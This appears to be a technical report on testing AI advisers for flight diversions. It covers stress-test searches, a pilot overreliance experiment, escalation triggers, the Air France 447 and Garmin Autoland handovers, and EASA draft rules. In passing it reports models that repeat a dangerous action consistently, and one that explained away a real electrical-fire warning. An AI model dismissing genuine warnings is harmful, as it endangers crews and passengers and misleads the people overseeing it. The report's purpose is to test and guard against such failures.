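The measurable part is still worth searching. In the jammed-slats case, a program could vary the wind, the fuel, the runway condition and the arrival time of each weather report. Ordinary code would then calculate how much runway and fuel the adviser's recommendation leaves. The search can use that margin, like the miss distance in ACAS X, to measure whether it is getting closer to a failure. At Birch, where a little more tailwind uses up the margin, the search might find a path on which the wind changes after the adviser has read the report and the adviser doesn't check again.

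The search could also vary the text, by rewording the pilot's question, leaving an expired notice in the document store, or moving the correct landing table from first to sixth place in the results. But it is difficult to estimate how likely each of these changes is. Katz and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of adaptive stress testing to language models that searches for unsafe prompts with low perplexity, meaning wording that a language model rates as likely. This would keep the search away from gibberish, but not from normal English that no captain would type in an emergency. The scenarios that Mascia and colleagues generated from incident reports also lack estimates of how often they would occur in practice.

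Testers can't calculate proper weights for importance sampling without knowing how often each case occurs naturally, but the frequencies of broad categories are sometimes enough. Suppose maintenance records show that 1 in 200 demands involves two failures at once. Testers run 500 such cases and 500 ordinary ones, and the adviser gives 10 dangerous answers, all in cases with two failures. Double failures then contribute an estimated 10/500 × 1/200, or dangerous answers in 0.01% of all demands. But the results for the 500 ordinary cases are still compatible with a dangerous-answer rate as high as about 0.6%, sixty times as much. If the adviser's main weakness is ordinary-looking questions, the extra tests should have gone there. Physics removes most of this doubt for ACAS X, because two aircraft that stay miles apart can't collide, but a language model can fail on a case that looks easy.

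The number of simulations is also a problem. The two-aircraft search ran up to 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions, or 200,000 in total. If an adviser needed 20 seconds for each answer, that many would take one copy 46 days and 50 copies about a day, which would be practical for a company. But experts who took half an hour to judge each answer would need 100,000 hours, so the search can only look for failures that a program can recognise. Experts should then review the few dozen worst cases. Testers should also rerun each of these cases several times because, unlike a replayed ACAS X encounter, it may end differently each time.

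Comparing two versions may be the easiest of these methods to adopt. When a supplier replaces the language model, testers could search for cases in which the new adviser recommends a runway that is too short and the old one doesn't. The search doesn't require a failure rate, and testers can add every case they find to the regression set.

A simulator for the adviser would also need a model of the pilot. EUROCONTROL used a standard pilot model, and in Lee and colleagues' version the pilot starts to follow the first advisory after exactly five seconds. A fixed delay can't represent how a captain responds to a paragraph comparing Birch with Cedar, because the captain may accept the advice, question it, or ask the other pilot first.

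## How pilots use an AI's advice: a diversion experiment

Testers have to watch real pilots to find out how captains use advice about where to divert. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 32 airline pilots that compared software that recommends an airport in an emergency with software that points out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. In one scenario the recommendation was poor, so the experiment gives some idea of how readily pilots accept bad advice.

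### Forward and backward reasoning

Pilots can reason forward from the situation or backward from a recommendation. In the jammed-slats case, a captain reasoning forward would note the failure, the fuel and the weather, list the airports within reach, compare them and then choose. A captain reasoning backward would start with a recommendation, such as "Birch", and look for something wrong with it. Airlines that teach FOR-DEC train pilots to reason forward, making the decision after considering the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits. A recommendation gives pilots the fourth step, the decision, before they have worked through the first three.

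Backward reasoning can work if the recommendation has a visible fault. It is riskier when the fault is something the software left out, because nothing on the screen prompts the pilot to think of it.

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice that one could have recognised as wrong, and underreliance means rejecting good advice. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), explains that experimenters usually just count how often people accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. These counts are easy to collect but can be unfair to the person, since following a source that is nearly always right may be sensible even when it is wrong. A test of overreliance should therefore use errors that a careful crew could find.

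### One assistant in four versions

The pilots flew a simulated A320 on a desktop simulator, with a tablet beside it. The tablet displayed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Zhang and colleagues gave eight pilots each version of the software:

- **No AI.** The table appeared only in an emergency and contained no advice.
- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the software ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights marked criteria that an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria.
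- **Continuous support.** The table was available from the start, with highlights for possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency the highlights changed to suit it, but the software never recommended an airport.
- **Both.** Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a weighted score that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from a trained model. They argue that it is still hard for a pilot to work out why an airport ranks where it does, because there are so many criteria. A language model might affect pilots differently, since it would also give a fluent written justification for its choice.

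Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order:

1. An engine fails after take-off from Geneva for London. The software recommends Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice, which was meant to establish trust.
2. A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software recommends Casablanca, the nearest airport.
3. A power cut closes Hamburg about an hour before landing. The software recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, but many other flights to Hamburg are diverting there too and it is filling up. The software has no data on traffic.

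The researchers told the pilots that the AI ignored anything not in the table, and encouraged them to consider other factors too. They also asked the pilots to think aloud, and recorded the tablet's screen.

### What the pilots decided

In the first scenario, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle, and the two who didn't had seen no recommendation. In the second, 31 chose Casablanca. The researchers had expected more resistance, because four other pilots who helped them prepare the scenarios had said they would go to Faro or back to Tenerife. Many pilots in the experiment also preferred Faro in general, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The pilots without AI chose Casablanca almost as uniformly, so the software probably had little effect on the choice. The four pilots' answers differed from the choice of nearly everyone who flew the scenario, which is a reason for caution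 when testers rely on a small expert panel to decide which airports are acceptable.

The third scenario separated the groups. The table also gives the number of pilots who named traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
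| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

If recommendations had no effect, a gap as large as 6 against 1 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the recommendation drew pilots to Hanover. However, the researchers made three such comparisons, and a strict correction for that would put the result just outside the usual 5% threshold. With eight pilots, the true share who would accept the bad recommendation could be from about 41% to 93%.

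The evidence that continuous support protects pilots is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the version without AI. A gap of 6 against 4 between recommendations and continuous support would arise by chance about 30% of the time, and the gap of 6 against 3 about 16% of the time.

The last column also suggests caution, because two of the seven pilots without AI who avoided Hanover made that good choice without noticing the trap. They had other reasons, such as Berlin being closer. Judged by how many pilots thought of the traffic, the group with both kinds of help did as well as the group with none.

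How the pilots reached their decisions supports the researchers' explanation better than the totals do. In the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations alone began with the recommended airports, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with options of their own. At Hanover, only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside.

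Highlights can also mislead pilots, steering them away from an airport even when the software makes no recommendation. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it, but several who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even while saying the runway was fine.

### How long they took

Recommendations might be worth some risk if they saved time in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues measured how long pilots took to announce a decision after opening the assistant or switching it to emergency mode.

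After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than those without AI. Pilots with continuous support were 99 seconds faster, and those with both were 119 seconds faster. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone. This difference and the 85-second one could more easily be due to chance than the other two. Times in the Hamburg scenario hardly differed, probably because nobody was in a hurry.

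Pilots given only recommendations were no faster than those with continuous support. The researchers' explanation is that pilots who hadn't prepared had to check the recommendation first. In the medical emergency, six of the eight pilots with both kinds of help used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. But the two groups with continuous support could also study the airports before timing began, so some of their advantage may come from that earlier work, which is still useful in an emergency but takes time and effort.

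### What pilots want from an adviser

For 30 of the 32 pilots, the main benefit was having all the information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot described the danger as thinking "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Everyone accepted the highlights in principle, although seven insisted that the highlights had to make sense.

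An earlier feedback study suggested that pilots don't want to judge an adviser's reliability during an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups, one that gave hints and one that ranked airports. They asked what the pilots would do if the best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone that the software didn't know about. The pilots answered that the software had to be reliable enough for this not to happen. One said that if he had to worry about missing information, "it occupies me more than taking the decision myself".

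These pilots refused to do what researchers call trust calibration, which means deciding case by case how far to believe the system. They also said that they never trust anything blindly, which seems to contradict the refusal. Zhang reports the same attitude from a later study with eight pilots and interprets it as a wish to check information as part of their own reasoning, rather than audit a finished answer as a separate task. Three loosely analysed interviews can't establish how pilots behave, but a safety case that depends on the captain auditing every recommendation assumes that captains will do what these captains said they wouldn't.

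Two other interview remarks concern pilots' reliance on the tool. One pilot had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years, so he would hardly know a tool he opened only for diversions. Another said that following a certified tool would help him defend a decision in court, which gives pilots a reason to accept advice they doubt.

Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, compared three kinds of assistance with six airline pilots, who talked through a flight from Marseille to Munich using a mock-up. One assistant offered three routes. Another offered a single route when the threat was minor and three otherwise. The last offered two routes that balanced passenger comfort, the airline's profit and the pilot's mental workload differently. Pilots decided quickly with the assistant that could offer a single route, and the researchers suspected that they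 sometimes accepted that route just because it was offered. Overall, the pilots preferred being offered three routes. The study reports no decision times and only descriptive results, but the researchers' suspicion fits what happened at Hanover.

### Tests with two-pilot crews and jammed controls

The German aerospace centre, DLR, has built an app that ranks airports by distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway length and crosswind. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested it with seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator. The flaps jammed shortly after take-off, and bad weather limited the choice of airports. The pilots liked the app and reported an average workload of 7.41 out of 100. The researchers conclude that the app lowers workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it, so the low score may instead reflect an easy scenario. They don't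 report which airports the crews chose.

In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed a related prototype to 14 pilots by video call, using one scenario with a jammed rudder and another with a hydraulic leak. Most features got good ratings, but 13 pilots said the filter for airline airports did not cover what an airline needs, and suggested adding maintenance, medical care and ground handling. As with the traffic at Hanover, a ranking may omit facts like these that a pilot may know to ask about.

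Another DLR study examined jammed slats on an A320, the same failure as in the diversion adviser's example. This report relies on a vendor's summary of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Eleven pilots considered a flight from Bilbao to Dublin on which no alternate was ideal. Fuel became their most important criterion, followed by weather and spare runway. They set different personal limits and often chose differently in similar circumstances, which supports accepting either Birch or Cedar in the jammed-slats case.

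Good ratings and low workload don't show whether crews catch errors, because a crew that accepted every recommendation without checking might also report very little workload.

### Whether explanations solve the problem

Zhang and colleagues' software gave pilots some explanation of its advice, which is a common proposal for helping them tell good advice from bad. It displayed its criteria and marked the ones each airport failed. Six of eight pilots still went to Hanover. The display was accurate, but it covered only the factors in the score, which did not include traffic.

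Explanations of an AI's advice have had mixed effects in experiments with the general public. Zhang describes an online study in which 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the decision was easy, but they helped less as decisions got harder, and in the hardest cases they tended to increase overreliance. In a second study, 34 people did an image-recognition task, and explanations had no significant effect. People who have no idea of the answer can't easily judge the reasons for it. Pilots know far more about their task than these participants did about theirs, so the results may not transfer directly, but a pilot is also most likely to want advice when the decision is hard.

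Zhang, however, cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the recommendation easier to check. This suggests building explanations that help pilots check the advice. If the diversion adviser recommended Alder from the normal landing table, the words "landing distance with slats working" next to the figure would let a captain spot the mistake in seconds, whereas a well-written paragraph on Alder's advantages would not. In Schlichting and colleagues' Seattle scenario, LeRAAT advised landing at once because more systems might fail if the flight continued, a reason that a pilot on final approach has little chance of verifying.

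Pilots seem to want information they can check. In the diversion experiment, 17 pilots asked exactly what the figures included, such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach, while only three wondered why the software had recommended a particular airport. A line reading "traffic at Hanover: not checked" might have helped them more than a full explanation of the score.

Researchers can also make the model easier to understand. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares a neural network with two more transparent models and finds that one of those two offers the best balance of accuracy and clarity. A more transparent model may help engineers find faults, but only a test with pilots can show whether it helps a captain catch a wrong answer.

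### What training and design might change

Defenders of cockpit AI can fairly reply that these pilots had only an introduction to the software, flew alone and had no training in how it fails. An airline would train its crews, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic. Designers can also improve the software. The pilots suggested that it withhold its recommendation until they had made their own choice. One compared this to a good captain, who lets the first officer speak first. Zhang reports that such delays reduce overreliance in experiments, but that users dislike them.

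The reply is plausible, and the lower count at Hanover among pilots with both kinds of help is consistent with it. But other features of the experiment probably made the pilots more careful than they would be in service. They knew that researchers were studying how they used an AI, they had just heard about its limits, and at Hanover they had plenty of time.

Experience with a tool may also make people worse at rejecting its bad advice. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI's help, some in one sitting and others in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Both groups relied more on wrong advice as they went on, and spent less time on each decision. The participants were not pilots, and training might prevent the same change in flight crews. An airline that relies on training should therefore test trained crews, and test them again after they have used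 the tool for months.

### A trial of the agent and the crew together

To measure the miss rate that the diversion adviser's safety budget needs, testers have to give crews wrong advice at a known rate. A trial could work as follows:

1. **Use real crews.** Two pilots from the airline fly a full simulator with their normal tools, and also have to handle the aircraft and the radio. They have already used the adviser for several weeks.
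2. **Prepare ten diversions.** Some are urgent and some are not, because Zhang and colleagues' pilots considered fewer options when time was short. A sufficiently large expert panel decides beforehand which airports are acceptable.
3. **Make one recommendation in ten wrong.** The wrong advice comes at a random point after the third scenario. It copies an error that the agent made in earlier tests, such as using the wrong landing table, and the crew has the means to discover it.
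4. **Tell the crews that the adviser can be wrong,** but not when or how often.
5. **Let the flight continue after the decision.** A crew may notice the error on the way, so the scenario should run until it is too late to change course safely.
6. **Have other crews fly the same scenarios without the adviser.** One pilot chose Hanover without any AI, so not every bad choice is the adviser's doing.

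The main measure is the share of wrong recommendations that crews accept and don't correct in time. Testers should also count good recommendations that crews reject in favor of an unacceptable airport, since a crew that distrusted everything would do well on the first measure. Timing should start at the failure, not when the crew opens the adviser. Recordings would show how many airports the crew considered and whether anyone looked at the information that exposed the error.

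The share of wrong advice is a compromise. If half the recommendations were wrong, crews would soon stop trusting the adviser and would catch more errors than they would in service. If only 1 in 100 were wrong, 100 crews flying ten scenarios each would see only ten errors in total. At 1 in 10, they would see 100. Even that is probably far more than a usable adviser would make, so the trial may overstate how well crews catch errors in service. Testers could check this by giving some crews wrong advice less often.

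The number of crews needed depends on how precisely the miss rate must be estimated. The table gives 90% intervals, assuming one wrong recommendation per crew and an observed miss rate of 10%. The upper end of each interval is a 95% upper bound.

| Crews | Wrong recommendations accepted | Interval for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3% to 24% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 16% |
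| 200 | 20 | 7% to 14% |
| 400 | 40 | 8% to 13% |

A hundred crews is a reasonable minimum, and going from 200 to 400 crews gains very little. Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot €150 for about 90 minutes. At that rate, hiring 200 pilots for five hours each would cost about €100,000. The simulator and the crews who fly without the adviser would cost extra. Planting two errors per crew would produce the same number of results with half as many crews, but the second result would add less information, because a careless crew may miss both errors and a crew that catches the first will be more alert.

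Comparing two designs takes more crews, about 200 for each design to have an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. Few developers could afford that for every change to a screen, but they could use small studies like Zhang and colleagues' to choose the most promising design for the full trial. Airline pilots also return to the simulator regularly for training, so an airline could include one planted error in those sessions. It could build up its sample over a year or two, and by then the crews would know the adviser well.

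## Handing the decision to a person: Air France 447 and Garmin Autoland

An agent could advise the crew and leave the decision to them, or it could settle routine matters itself and escalate the rest to a pilot or dispatcher, who may be busy with something else. Aviation has examples of handovers in both directions. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and left two pilots to fly. Garmin Autoland takes over when a pilot can no longer fly. Engineers wrote the logic of both systems in advance, and neither contains a learned model, so these cases are evidence about handovers but not about language models.

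### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The French investigators' account, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), gives this sequence (times in UTC, 1 June):

- 02:02: The captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in charge.
- 02:10:05: The autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilot in the right seat took the controls and pulled the nose up.
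- 02:10:16: The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. He read out fault messages in no clear order and told his colleague several times to descend.
- 02:10:36: The left speed display recovered after 29 seconds. The aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots and was still climbing.
- 02:10:51: The stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The copilot applied full thrust and kept raising it.
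- 02:11:42: The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- 02:14:28: The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

The investigators simulated the first 50 seconds or so without pilot input, and the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed pitch or height. The crew therefore had a little time to think, but nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

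The automation contributed to the accident in other ways besides disconnecting. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The flight directors, bars on the display that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times, at one point indicating a climb. The stall warning was also flawed because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, where the computers treated the angle of the airflow as invalid. Lowering the nose late in the fall could therefore restart the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded to the warning by pulling up, which stopped it again.

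The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the displayed messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, so the crew had to work out the cause. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made the crew fear flying too fast. The stall warning had no visual signal, and another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

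The BEA also studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed indication on A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators were relying on that procedure, but they considered the risk under control because all 13 aircraft had stayed within safe limits. Even if crews had been using the procedure, 13 safe outcomes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence.

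### How Autoland takes over

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or after a loss of cabin pressure has triggered a sustained emergency descent. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, the system first holds the wings level and the speed steady, or climbs away from terrain, while it chooses an airport. It compares airports by fixed facts, such as runway dimensions, and changing ones, such as wind and rain. It then flies to the chosen one, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Autoland can't break off a landing and try again.

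Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but their automatic landing systems need two or three of each critical component and a suitably equipped airport. Garmin argued that an emergency system for small aircraft could be less reliable, because a flight with no one able to fly it would probably crash without the system. The FAA and EASA generally agreed, but required extensive flight tests and an analysis of possible failures. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed. The first approval came in May 2020, for the Piper M600 SLS, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

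This argument depends on whether the pilots are able to fly. A system that failed once in 100 landings would save nearly everyone on flights whose pilots were incapacitated. With two healthy pilots on board, using that system would be far more dangerous than letting them land the plane.

Autoland's first emergency use fell between those two situations. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator as saying that the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and that Autoland engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft safely.

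Both pilots were conscious, although the system announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially reported the event that way. The FAA's statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers. The operator later explained that the pilots had left Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, icing and the unexplained loss of pressure, and had been ready to take over. When The Air Current examined the case, the pilots had not given their own account and the FAA was still investigating.

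The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although a captain may depart from the rules in an emergency. Garmin had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would need. The crew could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. They were supervising the system, but the manual didn't mention that Autoland couldn't abandon a landing, which was one of its most important limits.

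More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, and *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reported another approval in September. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one real-world activation. One success is compatible with almost any failure rate, so the case for Autoland depends on its tests.

### When an agent should escalate

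A decision agent needs rules for when to stop and hand over. Six triggers cover most cases:

| Trigger | How to detect it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | Compare the aircraft, failures, airport and task with the approved list | A new problem that matches everything on the list |
| Sources in conflict | Compare the same fact in several sources | Sources that agree and are all wrong |
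| Missing data | Check that each required item is present and recent | A fact that nobody thought to require |
| Low confidence | Ask the model, or compare repeated runs | A mistake the model makes consistently |
| Irreversible choice | Calculate when each alternative goes out of reach | An alternative that the agent never considered |
| Decision reserved to the captain | Compare the proposed action with a list | Advice that arrives too late to leave a real choice |

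Ordinary code can check every trigger except low confidence. The code should read the original data, not the model's summary, which may already contain the mistake.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems. In two of the 13 earlier airspeed events, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. Two weather apps that use the same feed could mislead an agent in the same way.

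In the diversion adviser's jammed-slats case, choosing Cedar would mean landing below the fuel minimum. Only the captain may decide to do that, whatever the adviser's confidence. The aircraft would reach Cedar with 1,000 kg of fuel if it left now, but each minute of delay burns 40 kg. If the captain refuses to land with less than 600 kg, Cedar is available for only ten more minutes, and the adviser should display that limit.

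### Why a model's stated confidence is a weak trigger

A language model generates its stated confidence as text, usually from the same information and assumptions as its answer. A diversion adviser that had retrieved the wrong landing table could therefore recommend the wrong airport and report high confidence in it.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Some developers use agreement between repeated runs instead of stated confidence, but two 2026 studies suggest that this can mislead too. Immordino and colleagues' drone assistant was more consistent than correct. In Yuan and colleagues' simulator, Qwen3.7-max repeated its cowl-flap error so often that a score based on agreement would have given a dangerous action about 92% confidence. Neither result measures stated confidence directly.

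An agent that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. Testers should therefore also measure how many of the wrong answers are among those with the lowest confidence, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

Low confidence can still be a useful extra reason to escalate, but the other triggers should always apply, however confident the model is. This is because a model can explain away a real warning, as deepseek-v4-pro did with the electrical fire.

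### What escalation costs

In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. The table compares three settings for how readily it escalates.

| Decisions escalated | Wrong ones among them | Wrong ones left with the agent | Error rate of the rest | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1% | 0 |
| 500 | 80 | 20 | 0.21% | 420 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 5 | 0.06% | 1,905 |

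Escalating 500 decisions leaves 20 wrong among the other 9,500, or 0.21%. Choosing 500 at random would have caught only about five errors, so these triggers are good, but they still interrupt people needlessly 420 times. Escalating 2,000 decisions instead of 500 catches 15 more errors, with about 100 extra interruptions for each.

The 0.21% also leaves out the mistakes of the people who take over. The agent would have got 80 of the 500 escalated decisions wrong, or 16%. If the people also get 16% wrong, the handovers prevent no errors and the total stays at 100. A dispatcher with half an hour would probably do much better, but a startled crew with one minute might not.

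The airline with 3,650 real weather choices a year would take nearly three years to reach 10,000 decisions, so 500 escalations would average one every two days. Storms affect many flights at once, however, so most of the interruptions could come on the busiest afternoons, even if the average rate seems manageable.

### Testing the handover

Testers need to know the right decision in every case so that they can count both missed and needless handovers. If the agent escalates 80 of 100 wrong decisions, the true share it catches is probably between 71% and 87%. At a 1% error rate, finding 100 wrong decisions takes about 10,000 cases, so testers should also reuse errors from earlier searches and report those results separately. As with the handbook tests, each case should have a close variant that the agent ought to handle alone.

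The adviser has to hand over a decision before the time left falls below the time the crew needs. The time left runs until the last acceptable option disappears, and the time needed covers noticing the alert, understanding it, deciding and acting. On flight 447, the continuous stall warning started 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain returned to the cockpit 51 seconds after that. Testers should measure slow responses as well as average ones. Suppose crews usually need four minutes to choose between Birch and Cedar, but one crew in 20 needs more than nine. If Cedar becomes unavailable in ten minutes, the adviser has to escalate within the first minute to give 19 in 20 crews enough time.

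According to the BEA, a crew can respond reliably only if the signs of a problem are noticeable, credible and quick to identify, and if nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action. A good message from the diversion adviser might read: "Slats jammed. Birch: legal, 80 m of runway to spare. Cedar: long runway, 200 kg below minimum fuel. Decide within 10 minutes." Testers can show it to pilots who haven't followed the case, then ask them what is wrong and how long they have. They should also check that the message is true in every situation where it can appear. Autoland wrongly announced that a pilot was incapacitated because its designers had assumed that one always would be.

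Testers should check whether someone qualified is free to take each handover. If each one takes a dispatcher six minutes, one dispatcher can handle ten an hour, with no time for other work, and thirty in an hour would need three dispatchers. Testers should replay the airline's worst days with the handovers at their actual times and count how many would have waited too long. They should count a person as available only if that person has the authority to change the flight's release.

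If nobody answers, the agent should try a second person while there is still time, and it should never treat silence as approval. An advisory agent on a tablet can only repeat the alert, but an agent that can act needs a fallback that the airline has approved and tested in advance, such as keeping to the current flight plan. Continuing can be the most dangerous choice when fuel is low, so the fallback may have to change during the flight. Autoland is a fallback for a pilot who doesn't respond, and Garmin took about six years to get it from the first flight tests to certification.

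### Whether a human fallback is enough

Supporters of early use can argue that an agent doesn't have to handle everything if a person takes the difficult cases. The 13 earlier airspeed events lend some support to this argument, because those crews kept their aircraft safe without following the procedure. People can improvise when something happens that a system's designers didn't foresee. A limited trial with human backup also produces evidence about real handovers that a laboratory can't provide.

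The objection is that this arrangement gives people the hardest cases when they are least prepared. If the agent does the routine work, they get less practice and have been following the situation less closely when the alert comes. They may also be used to accepting the agent's advice. The BEA found that the safety model for airspeed failures assumed a crew would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the crew failed to control the flight path, which also prevented them from diagnosing the fault.

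One response is to remove the person from the task. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, told The Air Current that automating every part of a function is generally safer because it reduces errors in how people and machines interact. That works for engine controls, but nobody has demonstrated that a language-model agent is reliable enough for it. The King Air flight also shows that conscious pilots may end up supervising a system designed to work without them.

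The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if that landing had failed. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, asks what information and control a person needs before it is fair to hold them accountable. Rules on human oversight also have to address this question, because a captain who receives an unexplained problem with one minute left is responsible for the decision but has little real control over it.

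A human fallback is much easier to justify at a dispatch desk, where a dispatcher may have an hour to decide and a colleague to help, than in a cockpit when the crew has only seconds. A developer should claim credit for the fallback only in situations where tests with ordinary crews or dispatchers, including the slow ones, show that they can take over in time.

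## What regulators would ask for: the European draft rules

EASA, the European regulator, is deciding what evidence developers will have to submit before an AI agent may influence a flight. It has published two drafts, neither of which is in force. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 would set general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper gives guidance on a wider range of systems.

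### Where the drafts stand

EASA published the NPA on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March, and on 10 September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses. A second NPA, planned for 2026, had not appeared by then. It is meant to fit the general requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling.

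EASA (2026) released Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It isn't law, but it can affect projects before any rule exists. The previous issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, explains that the agency may refer to the material in individual certification projects.

The NPA is EASA's response to the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are meant to apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. The European Commission originally said those requirements would start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives EASA more time, but developers of flight software still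 need the second NPA to learn which duties apply to them.

### How the drafts treat language models

| Text | Techniques covered | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning, including deep learning | Classed as hybrid AI and left for later |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Left for later, with other generative AI |
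| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Included, with limits on how critical the use may be |

Supervised learning uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and reward. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules.

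Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reprints EASA's statement on the scope of the NPA. The entry for Issue 03 is less certain because it relies on mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the paper's opening chapters. According to the essay, EASA would accept bought-in models, such as language models, only under strict criticality limits and after careful evaluation of their performance.

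The diversion adviser could therefore fall under both drafts. If it used a small model trained on past weather to estimate the chance that an airport will close, the NPA's requirements would suit that model. The developer would have only the Concept Paper to work from for the language model that reads the manuals and writes the advice.

### Levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much of the decision they take over from a person. The last column shows how the levels apply to versions of the diversion adviser.

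| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works in the background, with no user and no link to a decision | Sorts old diversion reports by airport |
| 1A | Helps a person take in information | Lists nearby airports with their weather |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Recommends Birch and explains the case for Cedar |
| 2A | Acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Enters the route to Birch, which the captain can cancel |
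| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Shares out the tasks of the diversion with the captain and revises the plan as they talk |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can step in when alerted | Diverts the aircraft under remote supervision |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Diverts the aircraft unsupervised |

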